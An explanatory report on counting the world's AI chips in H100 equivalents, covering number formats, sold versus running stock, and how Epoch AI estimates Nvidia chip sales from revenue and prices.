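# The global stock of AI computing power: counting chips in H100 equivalents and projecting growth to 2028

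## AI chips, and the difference between chips sold, installed and running

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and using the model means multiplying and adding those numbers billions or trillions of times. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so an AI chip can do far more of them at once than an ordinary computer processor can. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips for computer graphics. Others include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. Together, these five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, the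 research organization that produces most of the public counts.

Most of these companies only design their chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of them, with Huawei's the main exception. TSMC also joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a step called advanced packaging. HBM is fast and expensive, and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand, and Epoch AI thought memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025.

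AI companies use the chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. *AI inference*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, defines training as changing a model's weights and inference as using them. A training run passes enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time, often over weeks and on thousands of chips. Inference happens afterwards, whenever somebody types a question into a chatbot and the finished model produces an answer. AI agents work through a task in many steps and need inference at every step, so one agent working for an afternoon can use far more inference than one person asking a question.

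### What a chip's specifications mean

The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is the usual unit for counting AI computing power, and this section uses its specifications to explain the terms.

Peak operations per second is the most arithmetic a chip can do each second. One operation is a single multiplication or addition, and since the numbers are usually in "floating-point" form, engineers write the speed as FLOP/s. For the main version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that are zero in a fixed pattern. On dense arithmetic, where it skips nothing, the H100 peaks at half that, about 1,979 trillion. Real programs run below these peaks.

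The number format is how many bits store each number. Fewer bits make each number less precise but let the chip process more numbers in the same time. The H100's dense speed is about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed of other chips too, so a speed quoted without its number format is hard to interpret. Over time developers have learned to make do with less precision, moving from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for the formats to shrink further.

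Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. The H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory and can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Dividing its dense 8-bit speed by its bandwidth gives about 590, the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte, as inference easily can, leaves part of the chip idle. In a model of the simplest design, generating each token (a word or piece of a word) requires reading all the weights. If the weights fill the H100's memory, the chip can read them about 42 times a second, so a lone user gets at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Serving many users together helps because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them.

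Thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the highest electric power a chip can draw continuously. It is up to 700 watts for the H100, and Epoch AI lists 1,200 watts for Nvidia's later B200 and 1,400 for the B300. A data center needs about twice the combined TDP of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. A million H100s would draw 0.7 gigawatts and require about 1.4 gigawatts at the site. Companies sometimes disclose their power capacity but not their chip counts, and the capacity can then be used to estimate the number of chips.

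### Why count the world's AI chips

The total amount of computing power limits how many models the world's developers can train and how many people and agents can use them. A laboratory with a million H100 equivalents (H100e, a unit that rates each chip by its peak speed relative to the H100's) could run dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e. Over that year, it divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and training on one side and inference for around a billion users on the other. A chip can't train a new model and answer a user's question at the same time, so the two uses compete for the same total.

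The world total also limits how long individual companies can keep growing at their recent pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the world total, so the chip industry's output directly limits their growth.

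Governments also want a count, since the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

Better software gets more training and more answers out of the same chips, which raises the limit that a given stock imposes. The number of chips therefore doesn't measure how much AI the world gets.

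### Stock and quarterly additions

The stock is all the computing power accumulated up to some date. Quarterly additions are the computing power of the chips that companies sell or take delivery of in one quarter. Each quarter's additions raise the stock, and the retirement of old chips lowers it:

stock now = stock a quarter ago + additions − retirements

In practice, Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count. The omission has little effect when growth is this fast. If additions and stock both grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up only 1/2.5⁴ of the total, or under 3%. If growth slowed, old chips would make up a larger share and the omission would matter more.

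The stock of computing power and the amount added each year can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is counted as one unit, 2025 added two units and 2024 added about 0.74, which leaves a stock of 0.26 at the end of 2023. The stock therefore nearly quadrupled in 2024 and tripled in 2025. If additions grew 2.7-fold again in 2026, the stock would grow about 2.8-fold. Its growth rate would fall toward that of additions, even though additions were growing as fast as before. The two rates are easily confused, so anyone quoting one has to specify which it is. In January 2026 Epoch AI announced that total available computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, but it had fitted that trend to the amounts sold each quarter, which are additions.

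About 20 million physical chips had been sold by the end of 2025, and their combined computing power was also about 20 million H100e. The two figures matched only because weaker chips, such as Google's small TPU v5e (about a fifth of an H100), happened to balance stronger ones, such as the B300 (about two and a half H100s), at that date.

### Sold, installed and running

A chip is sold when the maker has delivered it to a buyer, installed when technicians have fitted it in a data center, and running when it has power and is doing work. Months can pass before a sold chip is running, because the data center may still lack a roof, a grid connection or enough cooling.

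Take an invented company that starts the year with no chips and buys 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000 in successive quarters. Suppose that installation takes one quarter after delivery, and that connecting and testing takes one more. At the end of each quarter its totals, in thousands of chips, are these:

| Quarter | Bought this quarter | Sold, total | Installed, total | Running, total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
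| First | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 200 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Third | 300 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Fourth | 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |

By the end of the year, the company has bought a million chips and installed 600,000 of them, including 300,000 that are running. A report could truthfully give any of these three figures as the number of chips the company has. If it had bought the million chips in four batches of 250,000, with the same delays, it would have ended the year with 750,000 installed and 500,000 running. The gap between chips bought and chips in use therefore depends on how fast purchases are growing as well as on how long installation takes, and AI chip purchases have been growing very fast.

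Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online yet. A chip may be recorded as sold some time before its eventual user receives it, because Nvidia may record revenue when it ships to a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

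It is not always clear whether a chip has only been sold or is also installed and running. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) could not confirm that a million Trainium2 chips were operating at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. It still says Amazon had very likely acquired that many for the site, since a company has to buy chips before it can install them, and a count of chips sold only requires that they were acquired.

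Published figures also confuse these terms. Epoch AI attributes over 66% of the AI computing capacity "in use worldwide" to Nvidia, but bases this figure on sales data. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a separate count from an investor's publishing arm, lists each owner's Nvidia GPUs as deployed, installing or announced. Including the announced chips in a total would mix planned hardware with existing hardware.

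### Doubling times and yearly growth

Researchers usually express growth as a doubling time, the number of months a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. If the doubling time is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, so the quantity grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/T). If the quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time is T = 12 × log 2 / log g. For example, a quantity that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months.

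| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 10 months | 2.3 times | 12 times |

Researchers have proposed these doubling times for AI computing power. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for quarterly additions, for instance, is nine months. After three years, a doubling time of seven months gives almost three times as much growth as one of ten months.

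By the same arithmetic, if the stock of chips sold doubles every T months and chips take d months to go into service, the running stock is 2^(−d/T) of the sold stock. With a doubling time of nine months, 79% of the chips sold are running if the delay is three months and 63% if it is six, close to the 16 and 12 million out of 20 million above. If growth is steady and the delay stays the same, both stocks double at the same pace. If installation slows down, the running stock falls further behind the sold stock, which can't be detected from sales figures alone.

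### Who does the counting

Chipmakers seldom publish how many chips they sell. Nvidia's most useful disclosure came from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Both figures exclude China. Google does not disclose its TPU volumes, according to Epoch AI's description of its methods. AMD reports revenue for its data-center division but does not regularly separate AI chips from ordinary server processors. Outsiders have to infer sales from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and occasional remarks to investors.

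Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes free data on AI's progress and sells custom research and advice, does more of this work in public than anyone else. At launch, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* described its chip sales database as the most complete public picture of the world's AI computing power to date. Epoch AI has since added databases of who owns the chips and who uses them. These databases are not independent checks on one another. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's electricity into H100e using Epoch AI's own estimates of which chips Nvidia sold in which year. A newer database of chip imports, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, at least starts from different evidence, customs records.

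Where it can, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval, a range it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true number. Most of these intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, whose revenue and disclosures provide the most evidence, and least confident in those for Amazon.

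## How a chip is converted into H100 equivalents

A count in H100 equivalents starts from the number of chips of each type and weights each type by its speed:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second and counts as one H100 equivalent (H100e). Google's TPU v7 has a peak of about 4,614 trillion, or 2.33 times as much, so a million of them count as 2.33 million H100e. The total is the sum across all types of chip.

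Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses H100 equivalents (H100e) because a number of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a total in operations per second, and the H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in 8-bit formats because it understands that major AI labs now train in them and that they are common in inference. If a chip supports several formats of 8 bits or more, it uses the fastest. The speeds, which Epoch AI collects in a separate database of more than 180 chips, come mostly from manufacturers' datasheets, so H100e figures reflect advertised speed.

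### The ratios for ten chips

Epoch AI's sales database lists the number of chips and the H100e side by side for each type and quarter, so anyone can check the conversion. Dividing the H100e by the number of chips gives the ratio, and multiplying that ratio by 1,979 gives the speed Epoch AI must have used. These rows are from the January 2026 edition:

| Chip and quarter | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip | Implied speed (trillion per second) |
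|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia A100, early 2022 | 147,645 | 46,554 | 0.32 | 624 |
| Nvidia H20, early 2024 | 139,117 | 20,807 | 0.15 | 296 |
| Google TPU v5e, early 2024 | 416,458 | 82,702 | 0.20 | 393 |
| Google TPU v6e, spring 2025 | 659,478 | 611,825 | 0.93 | 1,836 |
| Google TPU v7, summer 2025 | 51,254 | 119,499 | 2.33 | 4,614 |
| Amazon Trainium2, early 2025 | 425,000 | 286,450 | 0.67 | 1,334 |
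| AMD MI300X, early 2024 | 34,445 | 45,514 | 1.32 | 2,615 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, early 2025 | 150,000 | 115,147 | 0.77 | 1,519 |
| Nvidia B200, early 2025 | 520,940 | 1,316,170 | 2.53 | 5,000 |
| Nvidia B300, summer 2025 | 541,067 | 1,367,022 | 2.53 | 5,000 |

SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* also lists 2,615 trillion for the MI300X. It lists two figures for Nvidia's B200 and B300 Blackwell chips: 4,500 trillion for a standalone chip, and 5,000 trillion for a chip in a GB200 or GB300 system, where two of them share one Nvidia CPU. Most buyers get the chips in these systems, and Epoch AI uses 5,000 trillion for every Blackwell chip. Even if all of them were standalone, the Blackwell totals would be only 11% too high.

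The Ascend 910C figure is the least certain in the table because Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the chip. Epoch AI assumes the chip is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. The values in its database are near the bottom of that range. For Trainium2, the database gives 67% of an H100, while the written methodology gives about 66%.

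### Dense and sparse ratings

Mixing dense and sparse ratings is an easy mistake that makes a ratio wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's sparse ratings assume that at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, so a model can get the doubled speed only if its zeros fit this pattern. The cloud company Spheron, which quotes Nvidia's documentation on the pattern, warns customers that real traffic doesn't get that speed automatically.

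Nvidia's headline speed for the H100 is the sparse figure, while Qualcomm (2025), another chip designer, usually quotes dense speeds. Dividing the TPU v7's dense speed by the H100's sparse speed gives 1.17 H100e instead of 2.33. Dividing the B200's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed gives 5.05 instead of 2.53. Either error is larger than the uncertainty in most of Epoch AI's chip counts.

Epoch AI seems to have mixed dense and sparse ratings itself, though not in its sales data. In an analysis of hardware trends, it states that the H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit integers than with ordinary 32-bit numbers. In the same analysis, it lists the H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory, at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. If the H100 has the same 32-bit speed, its dense 8-bit rating is only about 30 times higher, while its sparse 8-bit rating is about 59 times higher.

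The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI rates it on 8-bit integers, at 624 trillion operations per second. An 8-bit integer can take 256 evenly spaced values. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for an exponent, which lets it cover both tiny and huge values. This helps in training, where the adjustments to the weights vary enormously in size. Developers can therefore use the A100's integer speed for some inference, but they generally train on it at 16 bits.

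Using integers doesn't distort the conversion as long as both chips work at the same width. The technical reference *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100, which again gives a ratio of 0.32. But if the H100 trains at 8 bits and the A100 must use 16, the A100 is equivalent to only 0.16 of an H100. This hardly affects the world total, since A100s make up about 1.4% of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's data.

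### Counting at 16 bits or at 4

The next table repeats the conversion in other number formats. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, so the last column divides each chip's 4-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is its fastest.

| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits, against the H100 at 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | none |
| MI300X | 1.32 | 1.32 | none |
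| AMD MI355X | 2.54 | 2.54 | 5.09 |
| B200 (in GB200) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 5.05 |
| B300 (in GB300) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 7.58 |

Each of these chips has the same speed relative to the H100 at 8 bits as at 16 bits, because they all run twice as fast at 8 bits, as the H100 does. The same would be true of the Ascend 910C, but only because Epoch AI calculated its 8-bit speed by doubling its 16-bit speed.

The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, is an exception. Epoch AI uses a press report of 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which makes the chip worth 0.26 H100e. Other reports put its 16-bit speed at 345 trillion, which would make it worth 0.35. Chips usually run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the two speeds are hard to reconcile with that ratio, so at least one report may be wrong. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of these chips in 2025, too few to noticeably affect a world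 total of 20 million H100e.

The B300 and B200 are equally fast at 8 and 16 bits, but the B300 is 50% faster at 4 bits. The H100 does not support 4-bit arithmetic, so the B300's H100 equivalent at 4 bits depends on the comparison used. Moving a model from 8 bits on an H100 to 4 bits on a B300 increases peak speed by a factor of 7.6. Compared with a hypothetical H100 whose 4-bit speed is twice its 8-bit speed, the B300 is worth 3.8 H100s and the B200 is worth 2.5.

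The right format depends on what developers use, and public evidence on that is patchy. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced the training formats of notable AI models. The two main 16-bit formats each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. If 8-bit training, which was just emerging in May 2025, followed the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028. Training at 4 bits might follow, if developers can keep it stable.

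That seems to conflict slightly with Epoch AI's reason for counting at 8 bits, which is that major labs already train that way. But both can be true, because the largest models tend to adopt new formats early and their developers disclose the least. Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models. For chips sold through 2025, at least, the choice between 16 and 8 bits makes little difference, because the ratios are nearly the same.

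### Nvidia's Rubin chips

With Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the choice between 16 and 8 bits starts to matter a great deal. NVIDIA lists dense speeds of 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes the chip 4.4 times faster, where earlier chips only doubled. A Rubin GPU is therefore worth 8.8 H100s by the standard formula and only 4.0 at 16 bits. (By memory bandwidth, a rival yardstick that suits inference better, it is worth 5.7.)

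Nvidia and the Japanese company Noetra are planning a data center with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. It would count as 243,000 H100e at 8-bit precision and 111,000 at 16-bit precision.

Growth rates are just as sensitive to the choice of precision. If Nvidia replaced every B200 it ships with a Rubin and sold the same number of chips, the computing power it adds would grow 3.5-fold measured at 8 bits but only 1.6-fold at 16. This doesn't affect counts for 2025, because Nvidia had recognized no Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. It matters for projections to 2028, when Rubin should make up a large share of the chips. The 8-bit figure is reasonable if the labs do most of their work at 8 bits or below, but a developer who still trains at 16 bits will get from a Rubin less than half the computing power that the 8-bit H100e figure suggests.

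Two of Rubin's listed speeds can also mislead anyone who applies the formula mechanically. Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists 250 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, one-seventieth of the floating-point speed. Measured by its integer speed, as the A100 is, a Rubin would be worth about an eighth of an H100. Epoch AI's rule of taking the fastest eligible format avoids this. The headline 4-bit speed of 50,000 trillion is a sparse figure. Halving it, the correct adjustment for an H100, would give 25,000 trillion, well below the dense speed of 35,000 trillion that Nvidia lists.

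### Total processing performance

US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

For the H100 this gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the format makes almost no difference. The think tank IFP describes the H20 as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export thresholds. Epoch AI cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate of 2,368 for the H20's TPP. Dividing that by 8 gives 296 trillion operations per second, the speed in the table of ten chips, and dividing it by the H100's TPP gives the same ratio of 0.15. Bernstein's figure for Huawei's older Ascend 910B is 5,120, more than twice the H20's.

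TPP and H100e differ when a chip is unusually fast in one format. The B300's TPP at 8 bits is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, the same as the B200's. At 4 bits it is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.8 times the H100's. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, which again makes it worth 8.8 H100s. At 16 bits it is only 64,000.

Epoch AI uses both measures, and they rank the B300 and B200 differently. Its price-performance analysis uses TPP and finds that a dollar spent on a B300 in late 2025 bought 2.33 times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100, compared with 1.76 times for a B200. By that measure, the B300 looks like the better buy. At 8 bits, however, the two chips have the same speed, and the B300 costs about $43,000 while the B200 costs about $37,000, so the B300 offers about 14% less performance per dollar.

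The spending figures in that analysis also allow an estimate of how much the choice of measure affects the world total. They imply sales of about 1.5 million B300s in 2025. Rating each at 3.8 H100e instead of 2.5 would add about 1.9 million H100e, raising the stock at the end of 2025 from about 20 million to about 22 million. Because the whole increase falls in 2025, it affects growth more than the total stock. Additions in 2025 would be about 3.1 times those of 2024, compared with 2.7 times under the 8-bit count.

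AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, also reports computing power in H100e, but it counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 units of TPP per square millimeter of chip. This excludes the H20 and Google's TPU v5e, which has a TPP of about 3,100. In Epoch AI's data, these two account for 3.9 million chips, almost a fifth of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but only about 3.5% of the H100e. Two forecasters could therefore disagree widely about the number of AI chips in the world and still nearly agree about their total computing power.

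### Specifications on paper

Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy but still considers operations per second the most useful single measure, since the chips exist to perform operations. The speed of a real program also depends on software, model design, memory and the network between chips, which the formula does not include. For instance, the H200 counts as exactly one H100, although it reads its memory 43% faster.

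Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, in which arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. For inference, one H100e of AMD chips may do more or less work than one H100e of TPUs. Growth rates already reflect this difference between training and inference. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

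Chips fall short of their rated speeds even when they do nothing but arithmetic. The H100 hits its power limit before it reaches the 2,000 trillion operations per second on its datasheet, as SemiAnalysis pointed out in an article on number formats. These shortfalls distort the ratios between chips only when they differ in proportion. If an H100 reached 40% of its peak on some training run and an MI300X only 30%, the MI300X would do the work of about one H100, rather than the 1.3 its rating implies.

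Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly leave this out. For Nvidia's chips, the low and high ends of the H100e estimate are the low and high chip counts multiplied by the same fixed ratio. They reflect uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold, but not about the H100e value of each chip. Huawei, whose published specifications conflict, is the only company for which Epoch AI also allowed for uncertainty about chip speed.

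## Counting Nvidia's chips from its revenue

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model that converts the revenue Nvidia reports every quarter into a number of chips. For each type of chip in each quarter, the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the chip's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price

Compute revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts. The other three inputs are estimates, and price is the hardest to pin down.

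### From revenue to calendar quarters

Nvidia's data-center division sells all of its mainstream AI chips, and Nvidia splits the division's revenue into compute and networking. Networking means the cables and switches that connect chips to one another, so the model leaves it out. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, which gives these totals:

| Period | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
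|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feb 2022–Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| Feb 2023–Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| Feb 2024–Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| Feb–Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

The compute figure for the first year is an estimate because Nvidia gave no explicit networking figure for 2022. Any error in it has little effect on the current total, since about 80% of the compute revenue in the table came after January 2024.

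Compute revenue also includes AI software and a cloud service, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of compute revenue.

Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so the split relies on what its executives tell investors. They reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025, about a third of the total, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. By October 2025, the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Where Nvidia gives no breakdown, the model groups similar chips together, counting H200s with H100s and the weaker B100s with B200s. It leaves out the L40, a lower-grade data-center chip, so it counts any L40 revenue as H100 revenue.

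Dividing each chip's revenue in a fiscal quarter by its price gives the number sold. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters do, so Epoch AI converts the sales to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter.

### The B300 in the third quarter of 2025

Together, these steps give an estimate of how many B300s Nvidia sold in a quarter. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending on October 25, 2026, up 110% from about $51 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. If 84% of that $51 billion was compute, compute revenue was about $43 billion, or $42 billion without software and cloud. Based on Epoch AI's count, Hopper chips made up roughly 5% of the $42 billion, which leaves $40 billion for Blackwell. The B300's two-thirds share of Blackwell revenue is about $27 billion. At $43,000 each, that is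 a little over 600,000 chips.

The January 2026 edition of the database lists only calendar quarters, but working backward from them gives about 630,000 B300s for this fiscal quarter and 306,000 for the previous one. Of the 92 days from July to September, 65 fell in the later fiscal quarter and 27 in the earlier one. Each fiscal quarter has 91 days, so the calendar quarter's total is:

630,000 × 65/91 + 306,000 × 27/91 ≈ 541,000 chips

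Epoch AI lists 541,067 chips, with a 90% interval from about 461,000 to 638,000. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that is 1.37 million H100e, with an interval from 1.16 to 1.61 million. The database also puts the cost of these chips at about $23.3 billion. Nvidia never reported that figure, which is the number of chips multiplied by a price of $43,000, so it can't be used to check the chip count.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. The model's price for a B300 ranges from $38,000 to $49,000. Dividing $23.3 billion by those two prices gives 612,000 and 475,000 chips, a range that covers more than three-quarters of the published interval.

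The assumption of constant sales matters less. Nvidia sold B300s about twice as fast in the later fiscal quarter as in the earlier one. If sales rose steadily, the model assigns too few chips to July and too many to August and September, and the two errors partly cancel. The errors also only move chips between neighboring quarters, so they don't change the total stock.

### Where the prices come from

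Nvidia doesn't publish price lists for its current AI chips. Epoch AI collects press reports and analysts' estimates and sets a range for each chip:

| Chip | Range used | Some of the evidence |
|---|---:|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | About $10,000 for a chip on its own |
| H100/H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $24,000 per chip, or $34,000 with its share of the server |
| H100/H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $20,000–23,000 for an H100 after price cuts |
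| H100/H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | About $24,000 per chip for a whole H100 server |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,000–15,000 per card |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | $36,000–49,000 per chip in a full rack |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 10–20% more than a B200 |

The model uses Nvidia's average compute revenue per chip, which can differ from the price of a bare chip. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and most of the revenue from the rest of the server also counts as compute revenue. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the chips alone. If Nvidia sold only complete servers, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would overcount chips by up to 38%. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. A 2023 estimate attributed about 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to H100 servers it had assembled itself, so the extra parts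 would have made up only about 6% of revenue. Epoch AI widens its price ranges instead of modeling the server market in detail.

Blackwell chips raise a similar problem with networking. Most of them go into the NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with its own fast network. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of B200s cost $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per chip, while analysts at HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of that money counts as networking revenue, which the model already excludes. Networking was 18% of data-center revenue at the time, and subtracting that share from SemiAnalysis' estimate leaves $36,000–40,000. Epoch AI settled on $35,000–40,000 and then widened the range to $33,000–42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled."

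We have less evidence on the B300's price. HSBC estimates that a B300 rack costs about 15% more than a B200 rack. The B300 also has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200. At $15 per gigabyte and Nvidia's usual 75% gross margin, the extra memory would add $6,000 to the price, or close to 20%. Apple reportedly paid $51,000–55,000 per chip for B300 racks, but it isn't one of Nvidia's bulk customers.

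Bulk discounts also affect the average price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip owners assumes that hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, pay less per chip than the average customer. Estimating the world total requires only the average price, but that average changes with the mix of customers. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year, which raised their share from about 31% to 44%. If these customers pay 9% more than hyperscalers, roughly the spread in SemiAnalysis' rack prices, the shift raised the average price by only about 1%.

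Counting H200s as H100s doesn't affect the conversion to H100 equivalents, but it understates the average price. The H200's extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, which at the usual margin would add about $4,000 to the chip's price. If half of all Hopper chips sold were H200s, the average price would be about $2,000 above the H100's, and using the H100's price would overstate the number of chips by about 8%.

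### Huang's figures for Hopper and Blackwell

The best outside check is the disclosure Jensen Huang made in October 2025 at Nvidia's conference in Washington. His presentation put the revenue from the 4 million Hoppers at $100 billion and gave Blackwell shipments as 6 million GPUs, not 3 million. It also forecast that Blackwell and Rubin would reach 20 million GPUs and $500 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) quoted Huang on the exclusion of China: "This is just the West." (The article also turned the 4 million Hoppers into 4 billion.)

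The 6 million Blackwells are 3 million chips. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, and according to small print on Huang's slide, the figure counted two GPUs per chip. Press reports often left this out. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025), for example, repeated the figure of 6 million units. Counting those units as whole chips would overstate computing power by 7.6 million H100e, which is more than a third of the world total at the end of 2025. The figure of 4 million Hoppers doesn't need this correction.

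Huang's revenue forecast fits the smaller count better. If the $500 billion covers 20 million chips, each brings in $25,000, which is less per chip than any reported price for a Blackwell rack. If it covers 10 million, each brings in $50,000, which is plausible if the forecast includes networking and other equipment. Nvidia has since changed how it names its racks. In October 2025 it called the coming Rubin rack the NVL144, after its 144 dies, but it now sells Rubin in a rack called the NVL72.

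With Blackwell halved, Huang's figures compare with the model's as follows:

| | Huang | Model | Difference in chips | Difference in H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +0.3 million | +0.3 million |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −0.46 million | −1.16 million |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −0.16 million | −0.86 million |

The model's total is about 2% short in chips but 7% short in H100e, because it undercounts the more powerful Blackwell chips. Rounding could explain the difference for Hopper, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million. It can't easily explain the difference for Blackwell, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which would have to be rounded up. Epoch AI argues that the head of a public company would be more likely to round sales down.

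The close match for Hopper is weak evidence for the model, because Huang's figure helped to set the model's prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January Epoch AI found a bug that had made Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting the bug pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above Nvidia's own figure, so Epoch AI sensibly raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

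The Hopper revenue figures don't match well either. The model attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, or around $30,000 per chip, while Huang's figures give $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI suggests that Huang may have rounded, or that the $126 billion includes revenue from servers, L40s or software.

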